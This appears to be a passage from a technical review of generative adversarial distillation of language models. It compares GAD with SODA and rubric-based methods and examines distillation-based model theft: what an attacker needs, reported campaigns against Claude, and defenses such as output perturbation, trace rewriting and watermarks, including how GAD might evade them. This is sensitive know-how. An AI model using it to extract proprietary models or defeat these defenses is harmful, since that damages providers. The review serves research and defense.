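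This is consistent with the density-ratio result, in which the ideal discriminator does separate A from B, because Cui and colleagues hold the teacher's score fixed. When the teacher and student sometimes give the same answers, raising the score of the teacher's typical answer also raises the scores of the student's copies of it, which spreads out the student's scores. The pressure toward equal scores dominates more easily when nothing the student writes resembles the teacher's answer.

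In a 1,500-step GAD run with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, about 8.5% of groups were nearly flat, meaning their scores varied less than 15% as much as scores did overall. This share hardly changed between the first 500 steps and the last 500. GRPO may mostly be amplifying noise in the nearly flat groups. Sampling more answers doesn't solve this, since doubling the group size from 8 to 16 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama only reduced the share of flat groups from 8.0% to 6.8%.

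Cui and colleagues added a second term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's sorted scores toward the spacing of a bell curve. They then amplified the larger score differences before GRPO used them. Fewer than 2% of groups still had flat scores, and all of those consisted of eight identical answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen's LMSYS score rose from 48.4 to 50.2. Longer answers don't explain the improvement, since their average length fell from 438 tokens to 328, almost exactly the teacher's 329.

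This remedy is slightly odd because it spreads out the scores of any answers that aren't identical, even equally good ones. The higher scores suggest that the discriminator still usually ranks them sensibly.

### How recognizable the student remained

If GAD fully succeeded, its discriminator could do no better than guess, and would be right 50% of the time. In Ma and colleagues' main run, the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh student answer about 89% of the time, averaged over 748 updates. That is far above 50%, but the average includes the early updates, so it doesn't measure the finished student.

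*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes judging distillation by whether a limited set of tests can tell the student from the teacher, instead of by average similarity. GAD improved the student's ratings but did not make it a close imitation by that standard. Some of the differences between student and teacher may be harmless, such as longer answers. After GAD, Cui and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 67 more tokens per answer than the teacher.

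A student can still be learning when the discriminator is highly accurate. Persistent negatives produced better students and a slightly more accurate discriminator, at 90%. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applied a similar method to a simulated robot arm and found that the discriminator's accuracy was a poor guide to the student's performance. One early discriminator reached 99.8% accuracy, but the robot succeeded on only 25% of attempts, about the same as before training. Weakening the discriminator to between 70% and 80% accuracy didn't help. Success reached 69% in a later run with a higher learning rate for the student, and eventually 77%, compared with 82% for white-box distillation.

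### Whether the student's answers need to be fresh

GAD spends most of its compute generating and scoring new answers. Chen and colleagues argued in April that this is unnecessary. Their method, SODA, collects one answer to each prompt from the student before any training, then briefly fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers. The rest is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model:

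L = −log σ(β log [q(y⁺)/q₀(y⁺)] − β log [q(y⁻)/q₀(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the teacher's answer, y⁻ is the student's old answer, q₀ is the student after the brief fine-tuning, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the student close to q₀. This is the same Bradley-Terry loss as before, but it uses the change in the student's log-probability instead of a discriminator's score.

SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen took about 4 hours with SODA, compared with 40 for GAD on the same kind of hardware. But Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper instead of retraining GAD and judging both sets of answers together, so a lead that small could come from differences in the judging. They also left out the 14-billion-parameter student, which had the highest scores in the original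 paper.

Chen and colleagues' own ablations are more informative. Replacing the student's old answers with another model's lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's score from 49.2 to 48.0, so training against the student's own mistakes does help. Collecting new answers from the student during training also lowered the score, to 48.5 when done at step 100 and 47.8 at step 200. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the improved student's answers no longer being clearly inferior. DPO pushes down every rejected answer, however good it is, whereas GAD's discriminator can give a good answer a high score. The result is therefore a reason not to refresh the answers in SODA, but weaker evidence that GAD's fresh sampling is wasted.

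SODA looks like the sensible method to try first for a small chat model. It depends on the teacher's answer nearly always being better than the student's, and Chen and colleagues themselves expect that condition not to hold for much larger students.

### Whether GAD transfers reasoning

Later studies added tests with checkable answers, which the original paper lacked. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on the LMSYS prompts, only 3.4% of which involve mathematics, and tested it on Math500. Its accuracy fell from 46.4% to 39.8% with SeqKD and to 44.0% with GAD. When they trained the same model on 30,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, its accuracy on Minerva Math rose from 11.4% to 14.0% with SeqKD and to 15.1% with GAD.

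*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first released in May and since revised, reports a comparison less favorable to GAD. Its method, ROPD, replaces the discriminator with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. For each prompt, the teacher writes four answers, compares them with eight student answers, and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria, such as whether each step follows from the last. It then checks each student answer against the list, with no label showing which model wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

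One training problem is to find an n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. None exists, because the expression is always odd. A partly correct student answer scored 0.77 under the rubric, and one that invented a derivation and guessed 337 scored 0.23. When the teacher instead gave each answer a single overall score, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55.

In January, *OVD* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler method called on-policy verbal distillation. The teacher reads the student's answer and rates it in words that correspond to a few discrete scores.

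Hong and colleagues compared these methods using Qwen3-4B as the student, with its extended thinking switched off. *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reran ROPD with another teacher and added a control that used reinforcement learning without a teacher, with a program checking the final answer. The table gives accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Training signal | GPT-5.2 teacher (Hong) | Gemini 3.6 Flash teacher (Zhu) |
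|---|---|---|
| None (undistilled) | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| SeqKD | | 23.1% |
| GAD | 27.5% | |
| Answer checking, no teacher | | 49.6% |
| OVD | 61.6% | |
| Teacher's single overall score | 62.5% | |
| ROPD | 65.0% | 53.3% |

GAD's gain amounts to about one problem. GAD rewards resemblance to the teacher, and a wrong solution can closely resemble a right one. Most of ROPD's gain probably comes from rewarding correct work, which a small model can often produce given enough attempts, rather than from rubrics transferring reasoning. In Zhu and colleagues' test, answer checking alone supplied 26 of ROPD's 30 points. The teacher mattered more for the 8-billion-parameter student, where ROPD led answer checking by 11 points, but on code ROPD did worse than answer checking at all three student sizes. In Hong and colleagues' ablation, training with rubrics that the teacher wrote from the question alone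 already reached 60.8%.

The test may also understate GAD. Hong and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own method, using the same training recipe for every reinforcement learning method they compared. That recipe covered about 17,000 prompts once, whereas the original GAD run made more than 600,000 passes over prompts, including the warmup. They suggest that the discriminator quickly learned to tell the two models apart and then gave all of the student's answers similar scores, but they present this as a plausible explanation and did not measure it. The gap was also much smaller with extended thinking on, where the student started at 70.4%, GAD reached 70.7% and ROPD reached 75.4%.

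Rubrics and verbal scores also require much more work from the teacher than GAD, which needs only one stored answer per prompt. ROPD needs four answers, a rubric and eight checks, or about 13 requests per prompt if each check is one request. Most of these requests have to be sent during training because they contain answers the student has just written. Hong and colleagues put the API cost of a full run at about $1,500. Zhu and colleagues' own method, in which the teacher locates and explains the student's errors, used 187 million teacher tokens to train one 1.7-billion-parameter student.

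Developers can combine imitation with answer checking. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) describes a pipeline for models that reason about images. The pipeline fine-tunes the student on demonstrations, uses adversarial distillation to bring it closer to them, and then rewards it for correct answers. For reasoning, this seems a more promising use of a GAD-style discriminator than using it as the only reward.

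## What GAD changes for model theft and for the defenses against it

Before GAD, a provider could largely block on-policy distillation by withholding its model's token probabilities. GAD needs only the model's answers, so withholding probabilities doesn't prevent it.

### What an attacker needs

Whether a defense works depends on what the attacker can do, which security researchers set out in a threat model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by a query budget (how many requests it can send to the teacher), a data budget (how many distinct prompts it has) and an interface profile (what the API accepts, how the provider processes the answer, and what comes back). The paper sets no limit on what the attacker does on its own hardware, since the provider has no control over it.

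Most of GAD's extra computation doesn't count by this measure, because the student generates its 3.2 million practice answers locally and the discriminator is trained locally too. The provider receives one request per prompt, as it does with SeqKD.

| Method | Distinct prompts | Requests to the teacher | Queries during training | What the API must return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 200,000 | 200,000 | No | Text |
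| GAD | 200,000 | 200,000 | No | Text |
| GAD with released answers | 192,014 | 0 | No | Nothing |
| ROPD | 17,000 | About 220,000 | Yes | Text |
| White-box on-policy distillation | Any number | One per student answer | Yes | Token probabilities |

The SeqKD and GAD figures come from the original experiment, and the ROPD figure assumes 13 requests per prompt. ROPD needs about as many requests as GAD in total, but the developer has to send most of them while the student trains. If the provider closed the account halfway through training, ROPD would stop, but a GAD developer who had already collected the answers could continue.

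Many providers used to return token probabilities but have since restricted them, partly because the probabilities make models easier to extract. The restrictions still block white-box distillation, but a distiller can use GAD's rougher estimate of the same reward instead. On-policy learning is therefore still possible without the probabilities, but it is less precise and more expensive.

Hiding the teacher's reasoning probably protects more. GAD can imitate only the text that the API returns. If the API returns only a final answer or a short summary, the discriminator learns nothing about the steps behind it. GAD was weak at transferring mathematical reasoning even when those steps were visible.

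Anyone can train on the GPT-5-Chat answers released with GAD, without querying the model, as Ma and colleagues did at Meta. Account limits can't restrict the use of a file that is already public, and a watermark introduced later won't appear in it. SeqKD can reuse the file too, but GAD can also use it to grade each new student's own attempts. The file will lose value as models improve, and it consists mostly of everyday conversation.

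Developers already found it attractive to reuse proprietary models' answers before GAD. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports a former Alibaba engineer's view that the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly, though the article cites no method like GAD. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a Qwen model.

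Chi and colleagues compared GAD with SeqKD only on the same 200,000 answers, so their results don't show whether GAD could match SeqKD with fewer. If it needed only half as many, a limit on queries would protect a model less than it does now.

### Reported campaigns and the dispute over them

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total is smaller than the number of answers collected for the GAD paper. The campaigns mainly targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools.

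White House official Michael Kratsios warned in April that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

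On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

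The two governments disagree more about the conduct than about the technique. The US agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, but object to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of providers' terms. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. In their paper, Chi and colleagues do not discuss misuse or say whether OpenAI gave permission for the training or for the release of its model's answers.

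No known public account describes any of these companies using GAD or a similar method. The closest is Anthropic's report that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. This resembles ROPD more than GAD, which doesn't use the teacher to score answers. Still, the report suggests that at least one accused company wanted more from a proprietary teacher than answers to copy.

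The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has used GAD this way, because a provider can't tell from its traffic whether a customer will use the answers for SeqKD or for GAD. Still, the reported campaigns focused on coding, tool use and reasoning, and a company after those skills would have had better options than GAD, which gets its best results in ordinary chat.

### Limits on access

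Anthropic uses classifiers to look for patterns typical of distillation, such as large numbers of repetitive prompts about one narrow skill, and other tools to find accounts that act together. It has also tightened identity checks for educational, research and startup accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other companies. The post gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't easily judge how much these measures protect Claude or how often they inconvenience honest customers.

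These defenses act before training begins, so if they stop a distiller from collecting answers, they stop both SeqKD and GAD. Methods in which the teacher grades the student are easier to detect because they require continual grading requests, one of the patterns Anthropic noticed in DeepSeek's traffic.

Defenses that alter or mark the answers are harder to assess because their effect depends on how the student learns. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a defense against a student trained with a discriminator. Libon and colleagues found that nearly all earlier evaluations of output perturbation used the same simple attacker, which sends each prompt once and fine-tunes on the replies. The claims below about GAD are therefore inferences from how its reward works.

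### Altering the answers

Output perturbation changes a model's answers so that they stay useful to readers but are less useful for training a student model. The US agencies recommend it for suspected distillers, and some providers already do something similar. OpenAI, for example, shows summaries of its o-series models' reasoning instead of the full text.

Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher chooses tokens. At each step, the provider uses a small proxy student to estimate which tokens would most harm a student trained on them, and makes those tokens more likely. Libon and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At useful settings, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. The teacher's loss is a serious drawback, because honest users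 would receive noticeably more wrong answers.

In trace rewriting, the teacher generates its reasoning as usual, and another language model then rewrites it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instructed the rewriting model to preserve the meaning and the final answer while making the text less useful for training. They then improved the instruction by testing candidate versions on proxy students. Student accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, with larger drops for stronger students, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved.

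Rewriting answers without that aim does very little. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen on 10,000 answers from a larger Qwen model and tested nine defenses. With the heaviest paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% without a defense. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the student's conversation rating from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but barely affected its mathematics or code. A provider that did this to everyone would also give honest users wrong answers 30% of the time.

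Removing the teacher's working cut the mathematics score of Jiang's student to 31.4%. No other defense greatly reduced the score, but this one also deprives honest users of the working. It would probably weaken GAD too. If every teacher answer is a bare number, the discriminator can distinguish the student's answers by the working they contain, and will reward the student for leaving it out.

The product-of-experts defense has the closest mathematical connection to GAD. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, suppose that v(y) measures how much an answer y would help a student. They prove that a teacher trying to limit this help, while staying close to its normal behavior, should multiply the probability of each answer by e^(−λv(y)), where λ sets the strength. As a cheap estimate of v, they use the log of the teacher's probability over that of a proxy student s.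 Substituting v(y) = log [p(y)/s(y)] gives

p_released(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−λ) × s(y)^λ

The released model is a blend of the teacher and a weaker model that stands in for the student, so it gives fewer of the answers that only the teacher would be likely to give. GAD rewards those answers most, because its ideal score is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The defense uses the same ratio, with the weaker model in place of the real student.

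In the earlier example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time. If the proxy matches the student and λ is 0.5, the released model gives A and B equally often. An ideal GAD student trained on those answers would learn to give A 50% of the time instead of 80%. Honest users would also get A only half the time, so in this example the defense protects the teacher only by making the answers it gives users worse.

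In practice, a provider would choose a smaller λ, and its proxy would differ from the student. Allouah and colleagues report that the defense has a teacher-time overhead of about 1.6 times on GSM8K, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest alternative, and that a judge model's ratings suggest it produces better reasoning. They also found that students that adapted to the strongest existing defenses were about 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than students that trained on the answers as given, and they conclude that distillation remains difficult to stop.

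Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, defend against distillation by altering the teacher's style. When a detector flags a user as malicious, the provider adds a precomputed vector to the model's internal activations. This pushes its reasoning toward one of four styles, such as adding an irrelevant digression or starting down a wrong path before correcting itself. The style changes from request to request. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, this consistently reduced what students from several model families learned, while largely preserving the teacher's accuracy. Users who aren't flagged get normal answers, but the study assumes that a detector exists and doesn't test one. An honest user flagged by mistake would get stranger answers without being told why.

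If GAD copies style better than wording, as Chi and colleagues argue, this defense could affect it more than it affects SeqKD. If every answer contained a digression, a discriminator could easily learn to look for digressions and would then reward the student for them. Switching between styles may weaken this effect, because GAD tends to copy one of the teacher's habits rather than all of them, and the student may end up with the least harmful one.

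The same reasoning applies to other perturbations. The discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the teacher's answers from the student's, including damage the provider has added. But GRPO can reinforce a flaw only if it appears in the student's own attempts. GAD's warmup makes this more likely because it first fine-tunes the student on the altered answers.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that defenses judged only after supervised fine-tuning can look stronger than they prove to be once reinforcement learning follows. It is unclear whether GAD would weaken a defense in this way. GAD rewards the student for imitating answers the defense has altered, so further training could just as easily entrench the damage those answers do.

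*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that does not lower the quality of any single answer. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely tokens. The defense derives those numbers from the meaning of the query and from how many similar queries the account has already sent. A person with one account gets the same range of answers as before, but a distiller who sends similar queries from many accounts gets answers generated from shared random numbers, and so learns less from each additional account.

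In a simplified version without prompts, every account receives the same sequence of answers. If K accounts send T requests each, the bound on the student's generalization error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 100 accounts, this makes the bound ten times larger, the same as for a single account. The full method links only similar queries, so its effect depends on how narrow the distiller's questions are. Diao and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and code.

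GAD's discriminator would also have fewer independent teacher answers to learn from. The student's new answers can't make up for this, because they contain no new information about the teacher. But the bound doesn't apply directly to GAD, because the proof concerns a loss calculated from the collected answers, and GAD's student learns from its own answers and a changing reward. The defense also targets distillers who want one particular skill, while GAD's original prompts covered general conversation.

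### Tracing a copied model

A watermark may help a provider prove that its model was distilled, although it doesn't prevent distillation. A typical text watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a set of possible next tokens and make them slightly more likely. Readers don't notice this bias, but someone with the key can test for it. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a model trained on marked text acquires a detectable version of the same bias.

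*TextSeal* (2026) describes a test of three watermarks in a teacher's reasoning. All three carried over to students fine-tuned on that reasoning, with signals far above the detection threshold. The watermarks had little effect on the students' accuracy: with equal amounts of training text, students trained on watermarked text scored between 78.6% and 79.7%, compared with 77.6% for a student trained on unmarked text.

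Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrite the teacher's reasoning to plant a different kind of mark, an association between a trigger and a target phrase. The provider can then prompt a suspected copy with the trigger and check whether it produces the target. They report reliable detection after a few queries, with almost no false alarms. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning to train their students.

In theory, GAD should pass on a watermark as well. If p is the teacher's unmarked distribution and p_w the marked one, the ideal score splits into two parts:

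log [p_w(y)/q(y)] = log [p(y)/q(y)] + log [p_w(y)/p(y)]

The second part of the score is higher for text that carries the watermark. Suppose the watermark makes favored tokens 10% more likely and all others 10% less likely. If one student answer has ten favored tokens where another has ten non-favored ones, the second part of its score is higher by 10 × log(1.1/0.9), or about 2.0. That is substantial compared with the 2.77 difference between A and B in the earlier example.

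A real discriminator would probably miss most of this. A secret key determines which tokens are favored, so the pattern looks random without the key, and the discriminator would have to infer it from labels on whole answers. SeqKD can learn the pattern more easily because it trains directly on every marked token. Discriminators are better suited to detecting visible regularities. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* uses them to look for differences in style, length and formatting that don't depend on the prompt. A mark based on those features might survive GAD better than a statistical one.

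GAD students also share fewer word sequences with the teacher than SeqKD students, partly because their answers are longer. A watermark tied to short runs of tokens could therefore be weaker in a GAD student. It probably wouldn't disappear, because the warmup is a full epoch of SeqKD on the watermarked answers. The next two adversarial epochs could either preserve the watermark or weaken it.

*Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the closest experiment, plants the mark in the teacher's grades instead of its answers. The students never saw those answers and learned only from the grades, but they still acquired the mark. It showed in the form of their answers and in how they solved problems, and it remained detectable after further training. A reward alone can therefore transmit a mark. This is directly relevant to ROPD and OVD, where the provider's own model supplies the grades. With GAD, however,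 the developer owns the discriminator, so the provider can influence the reward only through the text it returns.

Someone could test this without much expense by using an open teacher, training one student with SeqKD and another with GAD on the same watermarked answers, and comparing how strongly the watermark appears in each. Testing the GAD student after its warmup and again at the end of training would show whether the adversarial stage strengthens or erases the watermark.
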